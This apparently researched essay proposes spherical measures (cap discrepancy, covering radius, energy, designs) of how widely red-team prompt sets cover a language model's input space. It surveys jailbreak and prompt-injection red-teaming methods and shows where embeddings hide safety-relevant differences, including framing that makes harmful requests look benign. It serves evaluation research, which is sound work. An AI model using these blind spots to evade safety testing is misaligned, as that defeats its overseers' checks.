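# Measuring how much of the input space red-team prompts cover, using discrepancy, covering radius, energy and spherical designs

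## Background: red-team prompts as points on a sphere

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking an AI model to find inputs that make it produce harmful or forbidden output. The attackers may be people, or other language models that write prompts by the thousand. The finite collection of inputs they try is called a red-team prompt set. A language model accepts practically any text, so every prompt set leaves nearly all possible inputs untried, and anyone who relies on the results needs to know which parts of the input space the attackers reached. One way to find out is to use an embedding model, a neural network that converts text to a list of numbers, to place each prompt on a sphere with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Mathematicians have several ways to measure how evenly a set of points fills a sphere, and these can serve as measures of coverage.

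### The attack success rate

Most quantitative red-teaming studies report an attack success rate, nominally the share of attempts that produce the unsafe behaviour. A judge, either a person or another model, decides whether each response shows that behaviour. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published rates instead give the share of goals that the attackers met. A goal is a request, such as for help with a phishing website, and some studies count it as met if any one of many attempts succeeds.

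The number of responses drawn per prompt can affect the measured success rate more than anything else. Suppose a prompt has a 1% chance of drawing an unsafe response. Over 392 tries, the chance of at least one unsafe response is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own jailbreak method and 31% for an older one, but they counted the best of 392 responses to each request for their method and a single response for the older one. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 requests to the model Llama 2 7B Chat with no jailbreak, 50 times each at a very random setting, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. Some of those requests were harmless, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps.

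The judge's errors also affect the measured success rate. If the true success probability is α, the expected measured rate is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge labels correctly and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it labels as successes. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both have α = 0.5 and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the expected measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge's TPR and FPR differ between the models.

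Even a perfectly measured success rate would not show how much the attackers tried, because they chose the prompts. A team can score 100% by sending 500 rewordings of one working trick, while a team that tries 500 unrelated ideas and breaks the model with 40 of them scores 8% but learns much more. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off for attackers, in which relying on a single very effective strategy raises the success rate but makes the prompts less diverse. Adding more attacks doesn't help much either. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) notes that doing so is costly and does not guarantee broader coverage, because many attackers may target the same weakness.

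A success rate tells us about coverage only if we also know how the prompts are spread out. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) spreads them over a grid with ten risk categories, such as fraud and self-harm, along one side and ten attack styles, such as role play and misspellings, along the other. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. In every round, a language model rewrites a stored prompt to fit another cell, the target model responds, and a judge model keeps either the new prompt or the one already in that cell, whichever drew the more unsafe response. After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the stored prompts worked against two Llama models, and 98% worked against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Since each cell holds one prompt, these rates are roughly the share of cells that contain a working attack. A set of 100 prompts from a single cell could also have a 92% success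 rate, but that rate would describe only that cell.

### Variety, reach and distinct failures

People who discuss the coverage of a prompt set tend to conflate how varied the prompts are, how much of some stated space they reach, and how many distinct failures they find.

Variety depends only on how the prompts in a set compare with one another, not on what lies outside the set. It is therefore easy to compute, but also easy to read too much into. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) observes that a small set of dissimilar prompts is diverse but may still miss most of the prompts that would work. The level at which variety is measured also matters. *RedTopic* (2025) gives the example of CALM, which explicitly rewards variety in words and sentences but still produces prompts on a narrow range of topics.

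To measure how much of the input space a set of prompts covers, we first have to define that space. *SoK* (2026) does this for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. It sorts injections into six classes by how the attacker constructs them, and proposes that red teams count the classes they have tried instead of the prompts they have sent. By this measure, six prompts from six different classes cover more than ten thousand prompts from only two. The reasoning is sensible, but the paper offers no experiment showing that searching class by class finds more vulnerabilities.

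The number of distinct failures found depends on the target model as well as on the prompts. *ASPIRE* (2026), which describes a red-teaming system for agents, counts confirmed unique vulnerabilities and sorts them by consequence (such as a stolen credential), by injection method and by where the attacker planted the text. The same prompts would produce a lower count on a safer model, even though they cover the same part of the input space.

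Some published definitions of coverage mix up how much of the space an attacker explored with how often it succeeded. Hu and colleagues define coverage as the share of policy-and-language pairs for which their attacker finds more than 1,000 unique successful prompts in 10,000 attempts. They note that a higher value means either a better attacker or a less safe model. This measure may suit a company that wants to know where its model is weak, but it doesn't show how much of the space the attacker explored. A pair where the model resisted 10,000 varied attempts counts the same as one where the attacker's prompts were poor.

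*AutoPI* (2026), another study of prompt injection, separates the questions more. Its attacker generates injections from the same catalogue of techniques that the study uses to count coverage, so a high count could simply reflect how the injections were generated. As a check, the study also measures how varied the injections are using their embeddings, which don't depend on the catalogue. It first replaces each injection's goal with a placeholder, so that distances reflect how the attack works rather than what it asks for. It also compares all attackers at the same number of injections, because technique coverage and one of its diversity scores grow with sample size regardless of attack quality. With one of the embedding models, a rival attacker came out ahead with a mean distance of 0.53, compared with 0.48 to 0.50 for three others, including the study's own full method.

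### How a text becomes a unit vector

An embedding is a vector of n numbers that a model assigns to a text. Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2025), in *EmbeddingGemma*, give the full steps by which Google's small open model of that name computes one. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer with 24 layers computes a vector of 768 numbers for each token, using the tokens on both sides as context. The model averages these vectors into one, whatever the length of the text, and two linear maps then expand the average to 3,072 numbers and reduce it back to 768. Larger models work in much the same way. Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gemini Embedding 2*, describe one with n = 3,072, trained so that the first 768 or 1,536 numbers also work as embeddings on their own.

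As a last step, users divide each vector by its own length, which *Why Mean Pooling Works* (Hara, Kurita and colleagues, 2026) calls standard practice. Every text is then a point on the unit sphere, the set of all vectors of length 1 in n dimensions. The notation for this sphere is S^(n−1), because its surface has one dimension fewer than the space around it. Mathematical papers usually write S^d, with d = n − 1.

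The cosine similarity of two texts is the inner product of their unit vectors, x·y. It equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Since ‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2x·y = 2 − 2x·y, the straight-line distance between the vectors is √(2 − 2x·y).

| Cosine similarity | Angle | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 18.2° | 0.32 |
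| 0.7 | 45.6° | 0.77 |
| 0.2 | 78.5° | 1.26 |
| 0 | 90° | 1.41 |

Cosine is a poor guide to how far apart two points are when it is close to 1, because a small drop then means a large change in angle. A drop from 1 to 0.95 changes the angle by about 18°, while the larger drop from 0.2 to 0 changes it by less than 12°.

An embedding model's training determines what kind of similarity a short distance between two prompts reflects. Both Google models train on pairs of related texts, such as a question and its answer. Training raises the cosine similarity within each pair and lowers it between texts from different pairs. It does not account for whether two prompts exploit the same weakness in a chatbot, so an embedding can place dangerous and harmless requests close together, or two versions of the same attack far apart.

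### Caps, and why random directions are nearly perpendicular

A spherical cap is the set of all points on the sphere within a given angle of a centre. On a globe, the region north of the Arctic Circle is a cap. A 20° cap centred on a prompt contains every text whose cosine similarity to that prompt is at least 0.94, so a cap is a natural way to define a neighbourhood of similar prompts.

Intuition from globes fails in high dimensions, where two random points on a sphere are almost always separated by an angle close to 90°. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, give the exact density of the angle θ between two random points on the unit sphere in n dimensions, which is proportional to (sin θ)^(n−2). In three dimensions this is sin θ, so a globe has more surface near the equator than near a pole. With n = 768 the exponent is 766, so (sin θ)^(n−2)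 is close to zero unless sin θ is very close to 1. Angles therefore concentrate around 90°, with a spread of about 1/√n radians, or 2.1° for 768 dimensions and 1.0° for 3,072. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains this by treating one of the two vectors as the north pole. The other almost certainly lies near the equator, because nearly all of the sphere's surface does.

In 768 dimensions, a cosine similarity of 0.2 is more than five standard deviations above the mean for random directions, although it looks like no relation. From the same density, a cap that reaches 80° from its centre contains less than a millionth of the sphere, whereas in three dimensions it would contain nearly half. A 60° cap contains less than one part in 10^49, so no prompt set of feasible size comes within 60° of most of the sphere.

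Embeddings of real texts are not random directions. Schechter Vera and colleagues train EmbeddingGemma with a penalty on the squared cosine similarity of unrelated texts, which makes random pairs behave more like random points on the sphere. The training loss that Shanbhogue and colleagues describe for Gemini Embedding 2 has no such penalty. The uniform distribution on the sphere may match the distribution of prompt embeddings more closely for some models than for others, so the match should be checked for each model.

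### From grids and maps to measures on the sphere

Researchers have pursued variety in red-teaming mostly through grids, rewards and two-dimensional maps. Rainbow Teaming is the best-known grid method. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) extend the idea in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* by training a set of specialised attackers, arguing that word overlap and embedding similarity may miss differences in attack strategy. Hong and colleagues trained an attacker model with larger rewards for prompts that had lower cosine similarity to its earlier ones. It found more varied attacks than earlier trained attackers without losing effectiveness. For STAR (2024), Weidinger and colleagues gave 225 people instructions that combined a rule to break, a topic, a demographic group and other settings, and collected 8,360 dialogues. They embedded a sample of these together with dialogues from other red-teaming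 efforts, then mapped the embeddings in two dimensions with UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbouring points close together.

Weidinger and colleagues judged from the map that STAR had broad coverage and little clustering. Their cluster counts make this hard to confirm. Of the 20 clusters, the three with the most STAR dialogues hold 56% of them. The equivalent figure is 52% for Anthropic's dataset and 43% for the one from the hacker convention DEF CON. STAR's instructions targeted stereotypes and hate speech, so its designers wanted some concentration there. But a reader could not tell how concentrated the dialogues are from the map alone, because UMAP built it from each dialogue's five nearest neighbours, and the width of a gap on the map need not match any gap on the sphere.

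Measures computed on the sphere itself avoid the flattening. They come in four families:

- Cap discrepancy is the difference between the share of prompts that fall in a cap and the share that ought to fall there, at worst or on average over many caps.
- The covering radius is the distance from the prompt set to the point of the sphere farthest from it, and so gives the size of the largest hole.
- Riesz energy is the sum over all pairs of points of 1/distance^s, for some chosen power s, and it is low when the points keep apart.
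- A spherical t-design is a finite set of points over which every polynomial of degree up to t has the same average as over the whole sphere, so a prompt set's departure from that condition is a measure of imbalance.

Brauchart and Grabner (2014) remark in *Distributing many points on spheres* that integration, approximation and sampling each need their own definition of "evenly" distributed points. Red-teaming also needs more than one definition, because ranking two prompt sets by their largest hole can give the opposite order from ranking them by overall balance.

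Some of these measures have close precedents. Software testers measure how widely their test inputs spread, and *Persona Generators* (2026) scores sets of artificial personas by pairwise distance and by the largest empty ball among them, which it estimates from 10,000 random points. As of December 2026, no published work appears to apply spherical designs to red-team prompts, so the method has to take its definition from mathematics and its points from an embedding model, and use records of the failures that red teams find to test whether a balanced set of prompts is worth having.

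## Deciding what the prompts are supposed to cover

A coverage score compares a prompt set with a target distribution, meaning the prompts that the set ought to represent or reach. The phrase "the input space" does not specify a target distribution. In an example later in this section, changing only the target's weights lowers the score of one prompt set from 94% to 29%. The main possible targets are the whole sphere, the part of it that text occupies, a sample of real texts, and a written list of harms or attack techniques.

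### The whole sphere

Using the whole sphere as the target requires no data, and the target is the same for everyone, so nobody can adjust it to make a prompt set look better. The area of every cap is known exactly. But the sphere is far too large for any prompt set to fill and, worse, many embedding models leave half of it empty.

Suppose that N prompts have unit embeddings x₁, …, x_N, and that every pair has a positive cosine similarity. Let μ be their mean, (x₁ + … + x_N)/N. For any prompt x_j,

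x_j·μ = (x_j·x₁ + … + x_j·x_N)/N > 0,

because every term in the sum is positive. The point opposite the mean, −μ/‖μ‖, therefore has a negative cosine with every prompt, so it lies more than 90° from all of them. The hemisphere centred on that point contains no prompts. Adding more prompts moves the mean a little, but the same argument applies to the larger set as long as the new cosines are also positive. In fact the proof only needs each prompt's average cosine with the set to be positive, so a few negative pairs don't matter.

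If no prompt can land in one hemisphere, two of the measures will give very poor scores to careful and careless red teams alike. The covering radius stays above √2 whatever the attackers do. The worst-case cap discrepancy is at least 0.5, because the empty hemisphere holds half of the target and none of the prompts.

How often the condition holds depends on the embedding model. The squared length of μ equals the average of all the pairwise cosines, so the length is a quick check. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (Ren, Sun and Liang, 2025) reports lengths from 0.19 to 0.86 for 38 models, computed from 100,000 sentences of English Wikipedia. These lengths correspond to average cosines from 0.04 to 0.74. The paper deliberately included models with long means, so its sample doesn't show how common such models are. A high average also doesn't prove that every cosine is positive. Still,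 at a length of 0.85 the average text has a cosine of 0.85 with the mean direction, and few texts are likely to have a negative cosine with that direction. The model with a length of 0.19, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, is a likely exception.

Translating the prompts would not fill the gap either, at least for the one multilingual model that Ren and colleagues checked. That model's mean over ten languages had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with its mean for English alone.

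Subtracting the mean from every embedding keeps them from all lying in this hemisphere, but it can also make a narrow set look even. *IsoScore* (2021) shows that after this step the average cosine indicates a perfectly even spread, regardless of how the points are distributed. For example, if half the points are at v and half at −v, their mean is zero and their average cosine is about zero, but they occupy only two places on the sphere.

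### The part that text occupies

It seems fairer to ask attackers to cover only the region where text embeddings fall. The size of that region depends on the embeddings' effective dimension, which is the number of directions in which they vary substantially.

To compute it, take a large sample of embeddings, subtract their mean and find the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of the covariance matrix. Each eigenvalue is the variance along one of a set of perpendicular directions. The effective dimension, also known as the participation ratio, is

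(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, this gives k. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes it as a soft lower bound on the number of nonzero eigenvalues, since directions with little variance add only a fraction.

If the eigenvalues are 5, 2, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, their sum is 10 and the sum of their squares is 31.5, so the effective dimension is 100/31.5, or about 3.2, although the points vary in six directions. Another measure, the effective rank, is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues' shares, which is 4.2 here. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) explains that the effective rank is more sensitive to a long tail of small eigenvalues. The paper also subtracts the mean before computing either measure, because otherwise the mean direction dominates the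 eigenvalues.

Published effective dimensions for text are far below the nominal dimension. Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, found values of 15.7, 16.6 and 16.3 for models with 384, 768 and 1,024 dimensions. But the effective dimension depends on the texts as well as the model. For MiniLM, the first of the three models, Ren and colleagues report that the squared length of the mean is about 1.5 times the largest eigenvalue. The mean has length 0.19 on the Wikipedia sentences, so the largest eigenvalue is about 0.024, and the eigenvalues of unit vectors sum to 1 − 0.19², or 0.96. The effective dimension is at least the sum divided by the largest eigenvalue, so it is about 40 or more on these sentences, compared with about 16 on the texts used in *The Geometry of Forgetting*.

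Similarly, *From Topology to Retrieval* (Rottach, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) found that across 27 models and 11 datasets, an estimate of dimension based on nearest-neighbour distances depended more on the dataset than on the model. It also found that effective rank only begins to settle after about 10,000 texts. A set of N prompts can't have an effective dimension above N − 1, so a few hundred are too few to measure it well.

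Coverage is easier when the effective dimension is low, but it still takes many prompts. In a region with d dimensions, halving the size of the gaps takes roughly 2^d times as many points, or about 65,000 times as many when d = 16.

Nobody can list all text, so in practice anyone who chooses this target has to choose a reference sample to set its borders. Wikipedia would be a poor choice, because most of it has nothing to do with misuse and it contains few texts like a jailbreak written in a simple cipher.

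### A precedent from benchmarks

*The Evaluation Blind Spot* (Wang, 2026) applies effective dimension and a covering radius to AI evaluation, but to benchmarks instead of prompts. It borrows from stereology, the mathematics of inferring a solid body from slices. Each benchmark gives one number per model, like a measurement of the body's width in one direction. Wang uses the eigenvalues of the correlations between benchmarks to compute how many independent directions a suite of benchmarks measures.

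For the better-scoring half of the models on three leaderboards, the effective number of different things measured is 2.86 for a suite of 6 benchmarks, 4.74 for one of 7 and 4.80 for one of 12. The 4.74 figure is based on only 19 models. A more varied set of 31 benchmarks reaches just 5.71. Many benchmarks therefore repeat much of what others measure, so counting them overstates how many different things they test. The same is probably true of prompts.

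Wang then gives a theorem that bounds how much two models with the same scores can differ. Within the directions probed, the difference is at most ε + C·R·m^(−1/(d−1)), where m is the number of benchmarks, d the effective dimension, R the spread of the models, ε the measurement error and C a factor that grows slowly with m. At d = 5, halving the second term takes about 16 times as many benchmarks.

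This result assumes that a model's capabilities form a convex body, one without dents or holes, and that scores change almost linearly with capability. Across all models, linear fits explain 80% to 98% of the variation in each benchmark, but among the better half of the models they explain only 71% for the benchmark with the worst fit. Wang expects larger errors for safety benchmarks, which the suites did not include.

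Wang also treats the 12 benchmarks as points on a low-dimensional sphere and reports a covering radius 1.57 times a theoretical optimum. The covering figures look unreliable because the paper lists angles of 1.88 to 2.10 radians, while its formula allows at most π/2, or about 1.57 radians. The effective dimensions come from a standard calculation that doesn't depend on those angles.

### A reference sample

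A reference sample is a finite set of texts that stands in for the target. Other people can inspect it, and every text in it marks a point that a prompt could reach. But any kind of text missing from its source will also be missing from the sample.

Real user traffic shows what people ask, but few queries in it concern serious harms. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, about 5.9% of queries concern sexual content and 0.05% concern self-harm. A random sample of 10,000 queries would contain about five on self-harm, far too few to show whether a prompt set covers the subject. A developer also has no traffic for a model it hasn't released.

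User reports of bad behaviour depend on who has a reason to complain, and someone who asks a chatbot for help with a crime and gets it is unlikely to report it. Weidinger and colleagues mapped their red-team dialogues alongside real conversations that users had flagged. Of the 3,165 flagged conversations, 954 fell in a cluster about advice and recommendations, and only 13 in the cluster of requests for help with malicious acts. The malicious-acts cluster held 797 of the 3,767 dialogues from Anthropic's red team.

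Pooling public attack sets is an easy way to collect plenty of malicious requests, but the pool reflects what its compilers found interesting. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) clustered the prompts of five safety datasets and found that one concentrated on privacy and another on self-harm.

The wording of red-team prompts can also be unrealistic. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) took harmful requests from 31 public red-team datasets and had Claude rewrite each one as a real person would type it. For example, a plain question about making counterfeit money became a question about which home printer prints passable twenty-pound notes. The paper also found that in many public safety datasets, the harmful examples can be identified from their words alone. A prompt set that closely matched such a dataset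 might miss requests that are less obviously harmful.

### A written list

A list of harms or techniques can include attacks that nobody has yet tried, so it doesn't depend on past data. It is also easy to audit, and counting the covered entries needs no embedding. But a list leaves out whatever the people who wrote it didn't think of. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 test only predefined risks with predetermined triggers. They classified just two as finding unforeseen risks.

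An entry can also count as covered after very narrow testing. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) examined 40 benchmarks and found that together they cover most categories of risk. But 34 of them run only in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. The nine benchmarks that address the safety of several agents working together all use a sandbox and give the agents only limited tools.

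It makes sense to combine a list with reference samples. The list supplies the categories c and a weight w_c for each, and the samples show where the texts of each category lie on the sphere. The target is the mixture Σ w_c P_c, where P_c is the distribution of texts in category c and the weights add up to 1. Embedding measures can find gaps inside a category that checking it off a list would miss. *SoK* proposes a similar approach for prompt injection, in which a red team first tries each of the paper's six classes and then varies the wording within a class.

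### How to weight the target

Two hypothetical sets of 100 prompts cover the same four harms. Set A has 3 prompts on self-harm, 5 on hate, 12 on violence and 80 on sexual content. Set B has 25 on each. A simple score adds up the smaller of the set's share and the target's share in each category, so a perfect match scores 100%. The frequencies below are the WildChat rates that Yu and colleagues give, rescaled to add up to 100%. The severity scores are invented.

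| Weighting | Self-harm | Hate | Violence | Sexual | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0.7% | 2.0% | 11.4% | 85.8% | 94% | 39% |
| Equal | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 45% | 100% |
| Frequency × severity (5, 3, 4, 1) | 2.6% | 4.3% | 32.4% | 60.8% | 80% | 57% |
| Frequency × severity (100, 10, 50, 1) | 9.6% | 2.7% | 76.2% | 11.4% | 29% | 49% |

Set A is better under frequency weights, and set B is better under equal weights. The last two rows are more troubling because both severity scales rank the harms in the same order, but a different set is better under each. Someone therefore has to decide how many times worse one harm is than another, not just rank them from mild to severe. Few benchmark designers have tried. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels.

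Weighting prompts by how often people send them is useful for estimating how often ordinary users will meet unsafe output. Yu and colleagues estimate this by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are. These weights work poorly for deliberate attacks, because an attacker who finds a rare trick that works can repeat it many times.

Equal category weights suit a search for gaps, but the total weight of each subject then depends on how finely the list divides it. Splitting violence into two categories would double its weight. *TRACE* (2026) divides its source prompts into 20 groups, mostly by risk category and language, and draws 1% from each. Every group appears in the sample, but larger groups get more weight even though the sampling rate is equal.

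For red-teaming before a release, equal weights over a published list are probably the best default, with extra weight for harms the team can justify treating as worse. Computing the score under two or three weightings takes little work, and readers should know if the choice of weighting changes which of two prompt sets ranks higher.

### What counts as one point

The last choice is which text to embed. It could be the bare request, the wording of the attack around it, the whole conversation, or everything in an agent's context, and each choice produces a different map of the input space.

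Embedding only the bare requests captures which harms a team asked about, but not how it tried to get past the model's defences. Embedding the full prompt captures both, but the technique can outweigh the request. In *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026), the direct requests in one dataset average 18 tokens and the disguised ones in another average 142. If an 18-token request sits inside a 142-token prompt and the embedding model averages its token vectors, the request contributes only about an eighth of the average. To measure the variety of techniques, it is better to remove the request, as *AutoPI* does. *AutoPI* also masks names, addresses and account numbers, and instructs its main embedding model to represent a text's rhetorical strategy instead of its topic. A team that cares about both harms and techniques can compute two embeddings for each prompt and report the coverage of each separately.

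Some attacks only work over several turns, so the unit for these attacks has to be the whole conversation. Conversations vary widely in length, from 2 to 102 turns among the test conversations in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026). *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) found that length alone can change cosine similarity, so a set that mixes short and long texts may look more or less varied than it is.

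Whole conversations also include the model's replies. Weidinger and colleagues embedded entire dialogues, and two of their 20 clusters consist largely of the model refusing or failing to respond. The same attacks on a more compliant model would produce dialogues with different embeddings. Measuring what the attackers tried requires embedding only their turns.

An agent's context may contain system instructions, earlier steps, tool outputs and documents, most of which stay the same from one attempt to the next, so embedding all of it would make very different attacks look nearly identical. It is usually better to embed only the injected text and record where the attacker planted it as a separate category. This still misses failures that arise from the agent's history. For example, agents routinely summarise a long context to save space, and the summary may drop a safety instruction. None of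 the 40 agent benchmarks tests for this, and embedding a single prompt would not show whether a red team had looked for it.

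## What text embeddings lose or exaggerate about safety

Every coverage measure takes the distances between embeddings as given, so errors in those distances become errors in the score. Two prompts that differ in a way that matters for safety can have nearly the same embedding. This false closeness hides untested regions, because a red team that has tried one of the prompts appears to have covered the other. Prompts that test the same weakness can also have distant embeddings. This false distance makes a team that keeps rewording one attack appear to be testing new weaknesses.

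### Small edits that reverse the meaning

Text embeddings are known to make a sentence and its negation look more alike than they are. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compares the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with a paraphrase that human raters scored at 0.96 out of 1 for similarity. The model bge-small-en-v1.5 gives the negation a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the original, but gives the paraphrase only 0.89. Seven of the other eight models also place the negation closer, and one places the two equally close.

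The headline example is worse than most. For the close paraphrases in the same benchmark, the paraphrase was closer to the original than the negation was about 77% of the time, on average across eight models. For looser paraphrases, which raters scored between 0.6 and 0.8, the negation was closer slightly more than half the time. A negated sentence is therefore about as far from the original as a loose paraphrase.

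In *Sentence Smith*, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of edit. Their program converts a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changes one thing in the graph, and generates a new sentence from it. They kept an edited sentence only if a separate model was more than 90% confident that it contradicted the original. They then measured, for 29 embedding models, how often the edited sentence was at least as close to the original as a true paraphrase was.

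| Edit | Example | Edited sentence at least as close |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite word | big snake → small snake | 31% |
| Negation | you need → you don't need | 29% |
| Swapped roles | snake bites tiger → tiger bites snake | 21% |
| Missing detail | snake bites tiger → snake bites | 10% |
| Broader term | penguins can't fly → birds can't fly | 9% |

The low rates in the last two rows are less reassuring than they look because the filter removed most of the sentences that had become vaguer without contradicting the original. Dropping a detail or using a broader term usually produces sentences of this kind, so few of them reached the test.

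Safety researchers have written many pairs of prompts in which a small edit turns a safe request into an unsafe one. *aiXamine* (2025) uses the XSTest prompt set, which has 25 safe prompts in each of ten categories, all containing words that also appear in unsafe requests. One asks about killing weeds in a garden. XSTest's designers then edited safe prompts as little as possible to make them unsafe, for example by changing the target of a violent verb. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) uses 57 pairs of prompts that differ in exactly one word. Each prompt is harmless alone, but one of the two becomes unsafe when it accompanies a particular image, so an embedding of the text alone contains no information about the danger.

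Nobody appears to have published embedding distances for either set, though a team could compute them in minutes. The closest measured case is a medical example in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*. Frias (2026) took an instruction to withhold a study drug from participants who report chest tightness, and changed "withhold" to "administer". The two instructions have a cosine similarity of 0.96, an angle of about 16°, so a 20° cap centred on either one contains the other.

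### Shared topics, different risks

Two prompts can share a topic and many words but carry very different risks, such as a general question about how a poison acts and a detailed request for help in using it. In *PROMPT2BOX*, Bhuiya, Dasgupta and colleagues argue that vector embeddings mostly capture topic and so place vague prompts near demanding ones. In their example, a language model can write a romantic story but fails when the prompt also specifies a robot, an adventure and about 500 words. Clustering by vector groups the two prompts together, and their average score wrongly suggests that the model is bad at romantic stories in general.

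Bhuiya and colleagues trained a model to represent each prompt as a box in a high-dimensional space, with the boxes of specific prompts lying inside those of more general ones. They arranged 500 prompts in a hierarchy, once using boxes and once using vectors, and had a language model judge which of two similar prompts was more specific. Depth in the hierarchy matched the judge's choice 68% of the time for boxes and 53% for vectors, where guessing would give 50%. The poor result for vectors is unsurprising, since the distance between two vectors is the same in both directions and so can't show which prompt is more specific.

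Bhuiya and colleagues' other test bears more directly on coverage, which matters only if a model behaves similarly on nearby prompts. They predicted the quality of a language model's response to each prompt from the model's scores on the five nearest prompts. The best vector embedding reduced the error by 15% compared with a random baseline, and the best box embedding reduced it by 19%. Scores on nearby prompts were therefore weak predictors of how well a model would answer. The scores measured general quality, so unsafe behaviour could be easier or harder to predict.

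Benign prompts on sensitive subjects cause a similar problem. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) tested a detector for harmful prompts that tracks how a language model's uncertainty about the next word changes as it processes a prompt. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random benign one, so 0.5 is chance. On Llama and Qwen models, the average was 0.94 against ordinary benign prompts. It fell to 0.35 against benign prompts written to resemble harmful ones, so the detector usually ranked the benign prompt as more harmful. The detector uses signals from inside the target model, not an embedding model, so the result is only an analogy. But it shows that a method can separate harmful prompts from ordinary ones well and still fail on benign prompts that resemble harmful ones.

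Some evidence suggests that embeddings contain more information about harm than the distances between them show. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) trained a simple classifier on embeddings from a BGE model, and the classifier wrongly flagged only 5.4% of 15,000 benign prompts, some of which concerned violence, medicine or law. A classifier can give extra weight to the coordinates that indicate harm, whereas cosine similarity weights them all equally. But the 5.4% is an average over easy and hard prompts. If a tenth of the prompts were sensitive and all the errors fell among them, the error rate on sensitive prompts would be 54%. *Reflex-Guard* also notes that a research or educational framing moves a harmful request towards the benign prompts. The framed request is then too close to harmless prompts and too far from its own plain version.

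### One request, many embeddings

In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) measured both errors with the same texts. For each of 8,327 passages, a language model wrote a near-copy with one fact wrong and a longer rewrite that kept every fact. One near-copy replaced magnesium with beryllium in a sentence about charged particles moving near a metal surface. With a small embedding model, the average cosine similarity to the originals was 0.99 for the near-copies (a distance of about 0.13) and 0.83 for the faithful rewrites (about 0.59). The near-copy was closer to the original than the faithful rewrite was in 99.58% of cases.

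Length accounts for part of the gap, because the rewrites averaged 574 words and the originals 116. The near-copy's cosine was higher by 0.12 for the quarter of passages with the shortest rewrites relative to the original, and by 0.22 for the quarter with the longest. Attackers often wrap a short request in a long story, so this false distance is probably common in red-team prompt sets.

Text length affects cosine similarity much more in some embedding models than in others. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths and computed the average cosine between comments. As the length increased from 10 to 150 words, the average rose from 0.45 to 0.61 for a BGE model but stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 for all-mpnet-base-v2. Under the BGE model, a set of long prompts would look less varied than a set of short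 ones on the same subjects.

*An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) argues that text length has no material effect on the cosine similarity between embeddings, but its results don't rule out a moderate effect, even for the one small model it used. The paper computed the correlation between length and each embedding coordinate across 4,410 texts. No correlation exceeded 0.45 in size, and the paper concludes that no coordinate could shift the cosine much. But the correlations had a standard deviation of about 0.2, while chance would give only about 0.015 if the texts were independent and length had no effect. Weak effects in many coordinates can also add up to a larger shift in the cosine.

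*Embedding Style Beyond Topics* (2025) found that writing style also affects how widely embeddings spread, even when the topic stays the same. In Adeola's test on a separate collection of texts rewritten in different styles, versions of the same text had an average cosine similarity of 0.79. The model still placed them closer to each other than to texts with different content, with 99.87% accuracy. Rewording can therefore make a prompt set look more spread out than it is, even when the embeddings still separate its subjects.

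Misspellings and other character changes can move an embedding without changing the request. *SAGE* (2025) tests whether embeddings place a document with such superficial changes closer to the original than a summary, and the summary closer than a version with altered meaning. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scores 0.12 to 0.31 out of 1 on the test's three parts. The smaller text-embedding-3-small scores 0.03 or less, worse than counting shared words. The required order is demanding because a summary omits most of a document. Still, both models would often place an accurate paraphrase further from the original than a document with a different meaning.

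Added strings have less predictable effects. *Sticking to the Mean* (2025) identifies "sticky" tokens, which tend to pull the similarity between two sentences towards a typical value when added to the text. But *Reflex-Guard* suggests that combining information from the whole text dilutes the effect of nonsense strings attackers append to a prompt. Which effect dominates probably depends on the string, the model and the length of the rest of the prompt.

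Embeddings may both lose and exaggerate differences when requests are encoded. If an embedding model hasn't learned to decode a cipher, it can place the text only by its surface features. It might then put two encoded requests about unrelated harms close together, and each far from its plain-text version.

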